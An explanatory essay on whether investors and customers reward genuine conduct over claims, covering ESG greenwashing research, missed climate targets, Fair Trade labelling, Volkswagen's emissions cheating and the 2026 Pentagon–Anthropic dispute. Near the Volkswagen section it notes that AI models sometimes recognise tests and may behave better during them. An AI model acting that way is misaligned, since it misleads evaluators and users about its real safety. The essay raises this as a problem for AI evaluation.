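In 2022, Bams and van der Kroft found that companies that made more promises had worse results up to 15 years later. For emissions, though, promises from the most recent five years predicted slightly better results. They also studied a European Union law that made large companies report more about sustainability without requiring them to improve. It applied to German and Austrian companies but not to similar Swiss ones. The German and Austrian companies' cost of capital, which is the return that investors and lenders demand, fell by about 0.9 percentage points relative to that of the Swiss companies. That would save a company with €1 billion of capital €9 million a year. Bams and van der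 Kroft concluded that companies could raise money more cheaply by inflating their scores.

In 2026, with two more years of data and about 1,900 more companies, Bams and van der Kroft found that bigger promises predicted better results. They now describe most companies with ambitious promises as in transition. Investment firms that signed the Principles for Responsible Investment bought more shares when a company's promises grew, but did not respond to its results. When these signatories owned more of a company in transition, its shareholders later demanded a return about 0.27 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 7.2%. Its borrowing costs did not change significantly. Such companies also later obtained 7.1% more climate-related patents, which are harder to fake than a policy document.

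The patents are a good reason to take the newer interpretation seriously. But the signatories may have picked companies that were going to innovate anyway, and signing the principles is weak evidence of an investor's intentions, because US signatories' portfolios differed little from those of other investors. The "transition" group is also too broad to show much about promises, since it contains 74% of the companies, including every company with middling results, whatever it has promised. Because the main finding reversed between two versions of the same paper, it would be unwise to rely heavily on either.

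The versions do agree that agencies give a company credit for a promise before anyone can know whether it will keep it. Investors then act on the score. *Do Mutual Funds Respond to Mechanical Changes in ESG Ratings?* finds that ESG funds became more likely to buy a company's shares when its rating rose for technical reasons, with no change in what the company was doing.

### Evidence that investors look behind the words

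Other researchers have concluded that investors do distinguish conduct from publicity. Much depends on what they used to measure conduct.

A team at Kyushu University studied 2,636 listed companies in 31 countries from 2015 to 2022. They estimated each company's value from its accounts and expected profits, then compared the estimate with its market price. According to ScienceBlog's *Investors Reward Companies That Actually Do Good, Not Just Talk About It*, companies with better ESG performance were worth more, and performance mattered more than disclosure. Their share prices were also closer to the estimated values. ScienceBlog doesn't report how large these effects were.

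Overpriced companies moved closer to their estimated values, as did underpriced ones, so more accurate pricing isn't the same as a reward. ScienceBlog also describes the companies with better performance as having better scores. If these scores resemble the ones Bams and van der Kroft examined, promises make up a large part of them, and the study can't distinguish companies that do good from companies that only promise to.

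The evidence on borrowing costs has a similar weakness. Taddeo, Regoli and colleagues (2026), in *Green Talk, Costly Walk*, followed 411 large US companies from 2014 to 2023. They measured greenwashing as a company's Bloomberg disclosure score, which reflects how much it publishes, minus its LSEG score, which they treated as its actual performance. Companies with a larger gap had significantly higher borrowing costs. The link came from lasting differences between companies, not from year-to-year changes in a company's gap, so some other lasting difference could explain it.

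Because LSEG's score rises with policies and targets, a large gap doesn't necessarily mean that a company does less than it says. Kathan and colleagues had already tried the same measure on their European cases. The quarter of their sample with the largest gaps contained 98 of the 391 known greenwashing cases, or 25%, which is what a random quarter would contain. There is little reason to assume that the measure works better in the United States, though it may.

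The borrowing costs in the study are also partly estimates. When Bloomberg has too little market data on a company's debt, it takes the government bond rate and adds the usual premium for the company's credit rating. If the company has no rating, Bloomberg assumes one. The result may therefore reflect rating agencies' views of these companies more than whether lenders noticed any greenwashing.

### What happens to share prices after an accusation

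The former head of sustainability at DWS, a German asset manager, accused it of overstating how much it used sustainability criteria. Regulators in Germany and the United States investigated, and its share price fell sharply. *What drives stock market reactions to greenwashing?* (Dorfleitner, Eckberg and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such a fall is typical, using 296 accusations made against 128 large European companies between 2018 and 2023 and excluding any that coincided with other major company news.

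They used an event study, which separates the effect of news from ordinary market movements. They worked out how each share had moved with the wider market over the previous 100 trading days, and used this to predict its return after the accusation. If the prediction was a 1% rise and the share fell by 2%, the estimated effect of the news was −3 percentage points.

This is a fairer test than the study of borrowing costs because it doesn't rely on ESG scores to decide which companies were greenwashing. Many accusations came from campaign groups and may have been exaggerated, but the researchers read and graded each one.

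On average, the greenwashing accusations had no clear effect on share prices. Prices were 0.7% higher than predicted after 11 trading days and 0.7% lower after 61, and both differences were well within the range of chance. The seriousness of the greenwashing made no detectable difference either.

Some kinds of accusation did hurt companies. Over the first 11 days, companies accused of breaking laws or official standards lost about 4 percentage points more than those accused over their operations. Companies with assets under €5 billion lost about 5 points more than larger ones. When a general news outlet was the first to report the accusation, the loss was nearly 3 points greater, but the difference faded within a few weeks. In consumer industries, companies lost about 4 points more when the accusation mentioned things like fines or lawsuits.

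Small companies, legal breaches, and fines or lawsuits each had only about 20 cases, so the exact sizes of the effects are unreliable. But the pattern makes sense, because investors sold when the accusation suggested the company would have to pay for something, and a small company has less money to absorb the cost.

A higher ESG score also seemed to reduce the loss. In consumer industries, the estimates imply that an accusation involving a fine or lawsuit would cost a company with a score of 60 out of 100 about 11 percentage points more than a different accusation would, compared with about 5 points more for a company with a score of 80. Dorfleitner and colleagues suggest that a strong reputation acts as insurance. But companies can raise their scores by making promises, so some may be getting this protection from the same kind of publicity that led to the accusation.

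### Climate targets that came due in 2020

In the 2010s, many companies set targets for cutting their emissions by 2020. These targets are a useful test because each company chose its own goal and deadline. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) traced the outcomes using surveys by CDP, an organisation that collects climate data from companies. The study included only targets that lasted more than three years and covered at least 80% of either a company's direct emissions or the emissions from the energy it buys. The 1,041 companies in the study directly produced about 5% of the world's annual emissions.

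| Outcome | Companies | Announced the outcome in a press release | Received press coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 12 | 48 |
| Missed it | 88 | 0 | 3 |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 | 0 | 0 |

About 61% of companies met their targets and only 8% missed them. The companies reported these outcomes themselves, but those that reported missing their targets had cut emissions by less than those that reported success.

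The other 31% dropped their targets without reporting the results. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, the Finnish airline. When 2020 arrived, Finnair's financial statements did not mention the target, and the company had set two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

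Some companies replaced their targets with more ambitious ones because they were doing well, but most of those that dropped targets were probably falling short and had reason to hide it. Jiang and colleagues could check the dropped targets that specified a total amount of emissions, and 63% of the companies with such targets would have missed them. If the same was true of all 320 companies that dropped targets, around 200 more companies fell short, which would raise the failure rate from 8% to roughly 28%. The pandemic doesn't explain why companies dropped their targets, because only 15% of the cases happened in 2020.

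Energy companies were especially unlikely to admit failure. Of the 54 in the study, only two missed their targets, but 21 dropped them.

### The reward for announcing and the price of missing

When companies announced these targets, press coverage of their environmental record became more favourable and their environmental scores from MSCI and LSEG rose significantly. Share prices did not react. More companies received press coverage for setting a target (89) than for the outcome (51).

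Jiang and colleagues then compared companies that had missed their targets with companies that had met them. They found no significant difference in share prices over the three days around the news, in the tone of press coverage or in the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Environmental scores did not fall significantly either, except that MSCI gave lower scores to companies that had missed easy targets. With only 88 failures to study, they could have failed to detect a small penalty, but they found no sign of a large one.

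None of the innocent explanations the researchers considered accounted for the lack of a penalty. Investors might have reacted earlier, when companies began to fall behind, or forgiven them because the targets were ambitious or the pandemic had made them harder to meet. Emissions might also matter too little in some industries for anyone to care, but there was no penalty even in the industries with the highest emissions.

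A simpler explanation is that hardly anyone knew about the missed targets. Of the 78 companies whose sustainability reports the researchers could find, only 26 acknowledged missing their target, 16 of them explicitly. The press covered three failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, and all three companies had admitted them. The researchers found no sign that journalists were checking targets independently.

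FedEx and Kraft Heinz both missed climate targets, and the failures were reported in headlines. FedEx's shares then fell 4.2% further than expected over about two weeks, and Kraft Heinz's fell 5.8% further. Shareholders at both companies put forward environmental proposals the following year. Two cases prove little, since other news could have moved the shares, but they suggest that investors may penalise a company for admitting it missed a target. A company that quietly drops its target keeps its better ESG score and favourable coverage.

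If press coverage were the only check, the chance of catching a company that was faking would be about 3% (3 out of 88). In the earlier model, with a reputation worth 100 and 50 saved by faking, the penalty would have to be nearly 1,400 before real work paid as well as faking. Jiang and colleagues found that companies setting targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records, possibly because they had noticed how low the risk was.

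### When investors do react

Publicity only partly explains why investors punish some failures and ignore others. All the 296 greenwashing accusations were public, and on average they had no clear effect on share prices. Share prices fell more consistently when an accusation involved a broken rule or a possible legal bill. Investors seem to react when they learn of a failure and expect it to reduce the company's profits.

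Missed climate targets usually get little attention, and missing a voluntary target carries no fine. The extra emissions cost the company nothing unless a government charges for them. That would explain why Jiang and colleagues found no penalty even in high-emission industries. A steelmaker's emissions can be very important for the climate without having much effect on next year's profits.

*What You See Is Not What You Get*, the asset manager Mirova's summary of work by Kathan and colleagues, notes the common criticism that ESG scores measure the risk sustainability problems pose to a company, not the company's effect on the world. Even a perfectly accurate score would therefore give little credit for preventing harm to outsiders. This also limits studies that use ESG scores to examine how investors respond to AI risk.

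Closer scrutiny might help with the harms that investors do care about. Kathan and colleagues found that companies followed by more financial analysts had a smaller gap between apparent and real performance the following year. The link was strongest among high-emission companies, which have more to hide, but not significant among large companies. Analysts may also prefer to follow companies that are already more open, so the finding doesn't prove that their attention narrowed the gap.

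This suggests that investors will notice if an AI developer leaks customer data or breaks consumer law, because either could be expensive. They have less reason to react when a developer slightly raises the chance of a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. A developer's voluntary safety commitments also resemble the 2020 climate targets, because the company writes them, reports on its own progress and can replace them before anyone checks the result.

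Jiang and colleagues recommend requiring companies to publish their progress every year, on a fixed date that journalists and investors can prepare for. But disclosure rules alone may not be enough. Companies in countries that already required environmental reporting were more likely to drop their targets, possibly because dropping one was less embarrassing than reporting a failure. A similar rule for AI developers would need to cover withdrawn commitments as well as current ones.

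## What customers paid for: Fair Trade coffee and Volkswagen's diesel cars

Customers might reward good conduct more readily than investors do, because customers aren't buying to earn a return. Fair Trade coffee is a useful test because it benefits farmers the shopper will never meet. The programme guarantees certified farmers a minimum price ($1.35 a pound for one common type of coffee in the early 2010s), plus a premium of 20 cents a pound. It also bans forced and child labour.

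A shopper can't taste any of this, so it is a credence quality. But inspectors visit the farms and examine the contracts, and only licensed sellers may use the label. If the inspections are sound, a shopper can learn from the label what they couldn't otherwise know.

### A label on coffee bins

Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, tested a Fair Trade label on the two best-selling Fair Trade coffees in 26 stores of a large New England grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. Customers scooped the coffee from self-service bins. The researchers paired similar stores and randomly chose which store in each pair would have the Fair Trade label first. For four weeks, those stores had the label on the bins, while the others had a placebo label of the same size and colour that only named the brand. Then the stores swapped labels. The researchers removed other mentions of Fair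 Trade from the bins and the coffee stayed the same, so a change in sales would come from what the label said.

In a second experiment, the price went up by $1 a pound in half the stores at a time, with a sign linking the increase to Fair Trade. The other stores kept the usual price, with a sign that only asked customers to support Fair Trade.

| Coffee | Usual price per pound | Effect of the label on sales | Effect of charging $1 more |
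|---|---|---|---|
| French Roast | $11.99 | +8% | +2% (no clear change) |
| Coffee blend | $10.99 | +13% | Down by over 30% |

Sales of the two coffees together rose by about 10% with the label. Some of that increase came at the expense of other coffees, as sales of an unlabelled darker French roast fell by about 9%. Total sales of loose coffee rose by only 1.6%, which could easily be chance.

The French Roast result is impressive given how these customers usually responded to prices. In the chain's past sales data, a 1% difference in price changed a coffee's sales by about 4%, so an 8% increase would normally cut sales by about a third. The estimate for French Roast is imprecise, but even the pessimistic end of its range is a loss of only about 13%. The past data came from discounts, when shoppers may stock up, so they could overstate how sensitive people are to a price increase, but the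 overstatement would have to be large to explain the gap.

Buyers of the cheaper blend were about as sensitive to price with the label as without it. Raising the price would have cut the store's revenue from that coffee by roughly 24%. These customers seem to have preferred Fair Trade coffee when it cost nothing extra, but not enough to pay a dollar more for it.

*Socially Conscious Consumer* reports a similar split in outlet stores, where labels about labour standards increased sales among women shopping for more expensive items but had no significant effect among people buying cheaper ones.

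French Roast sold about twice as much as the blend, so the customers willing to pay extra were not a tiny minority. But they shopped at a fairly expensive chain known for supporting organic farming and social causes. The experiment took place during a severe recession, which probably made people less generous than usual. It also doesn't establish why customers paid more, since some may take an ethical label as a sign of better coffee.

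It helped that Fair Trade coffee cost little extra to provide. The farmers' 20-cent premium was under 2% of the retail price, and Hainmueller and colleagues note that many US retailers charged no more for Fair Trade coffee than for comparable coffee. A 10% increase in sales can cover a cost of that size, but it would cover little of the cost of months of extra testing before an AI developer releases a model. Safety could still decide which AI system people choose when the systems cost the same and work about equally well, and some people did move from ChatGPT to Claude in 2026 after a dispute over military use.

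### What shoppers knew and what farmers received

Most of these shoppers seem to have understood the label. In a survey of about 450 customers in the participating stores, 90% could identify what it represented. They were unusually well informed, since national surveys from 2006 and 2007 found that 39% and 23% of US consumers recognised the logo. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people who understand an ethical label will reward it, but it provides little evidence about people who don't.

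Customers can know what a label stands for without knowing how much good it does. When Hainmueller and colleagues reviewed the research on how certification affects farmers, they found only crude assessments. Some were case studies of certified farmers, and others compared certified farmers with uncertified ones without accounting for who chooses to get certified. If better-organised farmers are more likely to join, they may have earned more anyway.

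Fair Trade's organisers estimated that communities received about $103 million in premiums in 2012, when the programme included more than 1.3 million farmers. That is less than $80 per farmer and about 1.6% of the previous year's global sales of Fair Trade products, which exceeded $6.6 billion. Farmers may have gained more from the guaranteed minimum price, which these figures leave out.

The extra dollar in the price experiment is a problem for the same reason. Fair Trade's rules set the farmers' premium per pound of crop, so it does not rise when a shop charges more. French Roast buyers accepted an increase five times the size of that premium because a sign connected it to Fair Trade. They knew which cause they were supporting, but the sign didn't show how much of the dollar would reach it. Heeb and colleagues' investors, by contrast, were shown the amount of carbon savings, though they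 would pay about the same for half a tonne as for five.

### What people say they would pay

In a 2006 survey that Hainmueller and colleagues cite, over 75% of US coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents more a pound for Fair Trade coffee, and more than half said they would pay a dollar more. Yet a few years later, Fair Trade coffee made up only a little over 3% of US retail coffee sales. Some people's local shops may not have sold it, but others probably gave the answer that made them look good.

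The blend shows how such surveys can mislead even when people answer honestly. It kept nearly 70% of its sales after the $1 increase, about as much as an ordinary coffee with no label would have kept. That share seems to fit the survey quite well, but most of the customers who stayed were willing to pay a dollar more for that coffee with or without the label. In the survey, they would have counted as willing to pay a dollar more for Fair Trade.

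Real purchases can also be hard to interpret. In *Is There Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards?*, Hiscox and Smyth put labels about working conditions on towels and candles in a New York store and found a substantial positive effect on sales. In the later coffee study, Hiscox and his colleagues criticised this experiment because its design could not separate the effect of the label from other differences between products or weeks. The coffee study therefore needed its placebo label and the swap between stores. A poll in which most people say they would pay for safer AI would be much weaker evidence than either experiment.

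### What "clean diesel" buyers could check

The Fair Trade label had an inspection system behind it. The US government ran one for Volkswagen's diesel cars too, but the company cheated it for years.

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to smog and childhood asthma. Most of the harm falls on people outside the car. From late 2008, Volkswagen sold a range of diesels to Americans as "clean", claiming that their nitrogen oxide emissions were up to 90% lower. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, later sued. Its *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2017) describes the advertising campaign, much of which Volkswagen aimed at "environmentally-conscious" buyers. In one online video, two men put white coffee filters over the exhaust pipes of a Volkswagen and an ordinary diesel. The Volkswagen's filter stayed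 white and the other turned black. In another video, a woman held a white scarf to the exhaust and showed that the scarf was still clean.

A filter or a scarf catches soot, but nitrogen oxides are gases and pass through. The demonstrations may well have been genuine, because when engineers later tested two of the cars on the road, particle emissions were below the European limit except while the cars were burning off soot trapped in their filters. Like the hotel's towel card, the videos could give a false overall impression even if the fact they showed was correct.

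Consumer Reports' *FTC Charges Volkswagen With False Advertising* notes that Volkswagen charged a premium for these diesels. Their average price was about $28,000, according to the FTC. The premium can't all be attributed to cleaner air, because the advertisements also promised high mileage, enjoyable driving and good resale value. Owners could check the mileage every time they filled the tank, and it was good. The two cars averaged about 44 and 45 miles per gallon on highways in the engineers' tests. But buyers had to take the claim about clean emissions on trust, and it was false.

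### How the cars passed

A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a model in the United States. The carmaker submits its own emissions results, and the EPA repeats the tests for every new engine design and sometimes for others. Those repeat tests took place in a laboratory, with the car running on rollers. The FTC alleges in its complaint that Volkswagen knew how and when they would happen.

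Volkswagen installed software that detected emissions tests and turned the cars' emissions controls fully on. In normal driving, the software reduced them, which allowed a more powerful and durable engine. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 cars from the 2009 to 2016 model years had this software, and some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit on the road. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the company eventually admitted to a second engine setting intended to run only during certification tests.

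The EPA's instruments accurately measured the right pollutant, but only during tests that the car could detect.

### How a small research contract exposed the fraud

Researchers uncovered the cheating by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, knew that diesels in Europe polluted more on the road than in tests. It wanted to show European lawmakers that cleaner diesels were possible, and expected the American versions, which had to meet stricter limits, to prove it. It hired engineers at West Virginia University for about $69,000, according to the engineers' slides for a conference talk, *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

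In the spring of 2013, the team fitted portable measuring equipment to a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW. They drove five routes in California, covering city streets, a highway and a mountain road, and took the Passat to Seattle and back. They also had the two Volkswagens tested in the California regulator's laboratory. The legal limit was about 0.044 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre.

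| Car | In the laboratory | On the five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain road |

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) called the cars Vehicles A, B and C, warned against generalizing from three cars, and did not accuse anyone of cheating. But the engineers had checked the cars for faults and driven them with warm engines, when emissions controls usually work best. This ruled out two innocent explanations for the large gap between laboratory and road emissions.

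The report came out in May 2014. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December, but its engineers admitted to the software only in September 2015, after regulators had demanded an explanation. Its "clean diesel" campaign continued in the meantime, according to CarAdvice's *Volkswagen sued by US government over 'Clean Diesel' ads*. The scarf video dates from 2015 and reached at least nine million people.

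By then, Volkswagen had been deceiving American buyers for about seven years. During that time it became the country's largest seller of diesel cars, so the market was rewarding the fraud. Customers had no information to make them choose differently.

### What it cost Volkswagen

On September 18, 2015, the EPA publicly accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. The company's shares plunged, and its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned within a week. In 2017, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies, including conspiracy and obstruction of justice. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests* describes a "decade-long scheme" and a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. Volkswagen paid another $1.5 billion to settle civil claims by the EPA and the customs service.

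Those two sums come to about $7,300 for each of the 590,000 cars, or roughly a quarter of the average price. They exclude a separate multibillion-dollar settlement over the models with smaller engines. Repairs were also slow. The EPA and California approved the first modifications in January 2017 and were still approving others in July 2018. They rejected Volkswagen's proposed fix for one group of Passats.

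The threat of punishment had not deterred Volkswagen, perhaps partly because the company had little reason to expect a punishment this large. Carder and colleagues mention that the EPA had sued it over similar devices on four of its 1973 models, and that the company settled for $120,000. A penalty affects managers' decisions only if they believe they could face it. In terms of the model of real and apparent safety, F turned out to be enormous, but Volkswagen's managers may have expected it to be small and p to be close to zero.

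The losses also depended heavily on the law. Volkswagen had broken a binding emissions limit and lied to regulators who could bring criminal charges. Dorfleitner and colleagues similarly found that share prices fell more after greenwashing accusations when the company might have broken a law. If "clean diesel" had been a voluntary promise with no legal standard behind it, the same road tests might have brought Volkswagen only some bad press.

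### The damage to other German carmakers

The scandal also reduced demand for cars from Germany's other manufacturers. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) used changes in sales before and after the scandal to estimate that consumers valued these cars $2,057 less, on average, than they would have without it. It also estimated that the scandal lowered these manufacturers' annual sales by 34.6%.

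This is a very large effect for something another company did, and the precise figure deserves some caution because it depends on a statistical model of what sales would otherwise have been. But the reaction is understandable, since a buyer who has just learned that Volkswagen's official test results were worthless cannot tell by driving a BMW whether its results are any better. German engineering had been part of all these companies' reputations, so doubts about one spread to the rest.

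The earlier model left out this loss. If a rival's fraud reduced the value of an honest company's reputation by 35%, from 100 to 65, the honest company's gain from real safety work would fall from 40 to 5. Working harder on its own product would not undo the loss. Its best protection would be a check that buyers trusted to tell it apart from the fraudulent rival.

AI developers could be even more exposed to one another's scandals, because there are so few of them and their products look alike to many customers. Customers might instead reward a developer they considered safer by switching to it. The outcome probably depends on whether customers believe they can tell the developers apart.

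### What a buyer's inspection and a known test can miss

Ordinary buyers could not have discovered Volkswagen's cheating because, according to the FTC's complaint, the software was undetectable without sophisticated testing equipment. Even a long test drive would have shown them only how the car drove. A business that tries out a chatbot for a month before signing a contract learns just as little about the chatbot's safeguards.

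The West Virginia contract for the test that did work cost $69,000, or about 13 cents for each of the 550,000 Volkswagens and Audis in the FTC's complaint. But no single buyer had a reason to spend $69,000 on information that would mostly help strangers. A non-profit paid for the test for another purpose, and Volkswagen couldn't stop it because anyone can buy or borrow a car and drive it to Seattle. Outside testers of AI models often need the developer's cooperation to do anything comparable.

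The EPA's laboratory test measured the right thing, nitrogen oxides, but Volkswagen's diesel cars passed it without being clean. This is a different problem from that of the AI safety benchmarks that mostly measure capability. A test known in advance shows only how a product behaves during the test, and buyers have to assume it behaves the same way afterwards.

The assumption that a product behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use is now doubtful for AI too, because researchers have found that AI models sometimes recognise when someone is testing them. If a model also behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will overstate how safe it is. Volkswagen needed engineers willing to write the software, but a model might learn to do this in training without anyone at the developer intending it, so an honest company could publish misleading results.

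After the scandal, the EPA announced that it would start screening cars for defeat devices. Carder and colleagues suggested measuring emissions on the road and using "surprise" driving patterns in the laboratory, or changing the patterns regularly, so that a manufacturer couldn't design a car around them. An AI tester can likewise keep its questions secret and replace them often. The road test is harder to copy because the tester would have to observe what a model does for real customers, and the developer usually controls the records of that use.

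## The Pentagon dispute of 2026 and the users who moved from ChatGPT to Claude

Unlike Volkswagen's customers, who could not see what their cars emitted on the road, people who used AI chatbots in February 2026 could at least see how two developers treated the same customer, the Pentagon. Anthropic publicly refused a Pentagon demand and lost its contract, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later. Over the next few days, many Americans deleted OpenAI's ChatGPT or downloaded Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.

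### From the refusal to the courts

Judge Rita Lin heard one of the resulting lawsuits, and her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives a detailed history of the dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

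On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. Otherwise, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought fully autonomous weapons might eventually be necessary for national defence, but that current AI models were too unreliable to power them. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

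The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI's deal followed within hours, with limits that Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* described as similar to Anthropic's. Anthropic received the formal letter on March 4. The government had never before applied such a designation to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

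Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the results conflict. On August 27, Lin struck down one designation, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that anyone might manipulate a product so that it stops working, and the majority held that the person's motives don't matter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

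On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on those systems.

### What happened to the two apps

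The market research firm Sensor Tower estimates how many people download, use and delete apps. The table shows its US figures for the days around the dispute, taken from *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026).

| Measure | Change from the day before | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls, February 28 | +295% | +9% on an average day in the previous month |
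| Claude downloads, February 27 and 28 | +37%, then +51% | +9% for Google's Gemini over the same period |
| ChatGPT downloads, February 28 | −13% | +14% the day before |
| ChatGPT daily users, February 28 | −13% | Down 2% from the previous week |

Claude's downloads doubled in two days, and it reached first place in Apple's US App Store on February 28. On March 2, Claude had about 149,000 US downloads to ChatGPT's 124,000, according to estimates in ChatAI's *Claude App Downloads Jump as Anthropic’s Pentagon Clash Draws Attention*. An Instagram account called "quitGPT" gained about 10,000 followers, and 30,000 people upvoted a Reddit post calling on users to cancel ChatGPT.

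These changes are large, but we can't tell much about market share from a daily percentage increase without knowing the starting number. Suppose one ChatGPT user in 1,000 deletes the app on a normal day. A 295% increase would raise that to about four in 1,000. Uninstalls from February 28 to March 3 averaged three times their usual rate, so in this example about 1.2% of users would have deleted the app over those four days, compared with 0.4% normally. Some of them may have kept using the website or reinstalled the app later.

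The App Store chart favours a newcomer because it reflects new downloads, and many people who want ChatGPT already have it. Lee notes that ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times larger than Claude's. At that ratio, Claude could have doubled its audience by taking fewer than 2% of ChatGPT's users. Other estimates imply a smaller gap. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* gives ChatGPT 250.5 million daily mobile users, about 22 times the 11.3 million that another firm, Similarweb, estimated for Claude on March 2.

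Most of the weekend drop in ChatGPT's US users was probably due to people using the app less on their days off. The number of users fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but the drop from the previous week was only 2%. Worldwide, ChatGPT's daily users rose by 3% on Monday, in the middle of the boycott.

### Did the gain last?

Claude kept most of its new popularity and then added to it. At the end of May, it had 10.3% of the global AI assistant market and 245 million monthly users, according to Sensor Tower estimates in IT之家's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026). ChatGPT had 46.4% and more than 1.1 billion users, about 4.5 times Claude's audience. The gap hasn't necessarily shrunk from 60 times, because these estimates count monthly users and may include websites.

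Spending grew faster. Claude's mobile apps earned about $97.2 million in July, up from $7.5 million in January, according to 鞭牛士Bianews' *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (2026). ChatGPT's apps earned $312.2 million, up 28% over the same period. For every dollar people spent in ChatGPT's apps, they spent 3 cents in Claude's in January and 31 cents in July. Claude's downloads fell by 3.5% between June and July, so by then revenue was growing because users were paying more or because more of them were paying.

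Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reports that six-month retention among new users of Claude's website also rose, from 25% to 45%. These figures don't separate people who came because of the dispute from those who came for other reasons.

The boycott did not stop ChatGPT from growing. By June it had become the fastest app ever to reach a billion monthly users, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Its market share fell, but it had been above 50% only until January, so it may well have dropped below half before the dispute came to a head. Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, had already been gaining share. Fortune (2026) reported in early February that Gemini's share of the app market had risen from 14.7% to 25.2% in a year. In May it held 27.7% of the market.

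### Other reasons people may have switched

Claude was already rising in the App Store rankings before Amodei refused. It ranked 131st among free apps in the US on January 30, according to Digiday. Anthropic then ran Super Bowl ads about OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, and 9to5Mac reports that Claude entered the top ten on February 13. It was sixth midway through the week Anthropic lost its contract, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Claude climbs to No. 1 on App Store*. Most of its rise from 131st therefore came before the final days of the dispute, when it went from sixth to first.

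The number of daily Claude users followed a similar path. Similarweb estimated about 4 million at the start of the year, 5 million in early February and 11.3 million on March 2. Working backwards from the last figure with Lee's daily growth rates gives around 8 million just before February 27. About half of the growth since early February would then have come before the refusal made headlines. This calculation is rough because it combines US and worldwide figures from two firms. Newspapers had also been covering the negotiations since January, so the dispute could have contributed to the earlier growth.

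Anthropic had also recently released a feature for importing a chatbot's memories of its user, which made switching easier. By the summer, one index ranked Claude's newest model slightly above OpenAI's, which gave people another reason to choose it. Advertising probably mattered less later in the year. Rijo reports that only 0.46% of visits to Claude's website came from paid traffic, though that figure excludes people who saw a television advertisement and typed in the address.

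Politics may also have mattered. Axios notes that some people said they switched because of a $25 million donation from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Trump. Users who left ChatGPT for that reason were punishing a political choice, but the download figures don't distinguish them from users who cared about autonomous weapons.

The dispute still explains the sudden change better than anything else. Claude's downloads jumped on the two days when the news broke, Gemini's rose much less, and one-star reviews of ChatGPT increased by 775% in a day. The dispute is a much weaker explanation for Claude's revenue five months later.

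### What the refusal revealed about Anthropic

In Spence's terms, the refusal was a better signal than a published pledge. Losing the contract would hurt any developer, but one with no objection to either use would gain only publicity from refusing, so it would refuse only if it expected the publicity to be worth more than the contract. Amodei refused after hearing Hegseth's threats, so he knew that Anthropic might lose far more than $200 million.

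Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic was using the talks for its own public relations. But the court record shows Amodei defending the two limits in private emails starting in December, before the newspapers were interested. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon replace Claude. A company interested only in attention would have had less reason to do either.

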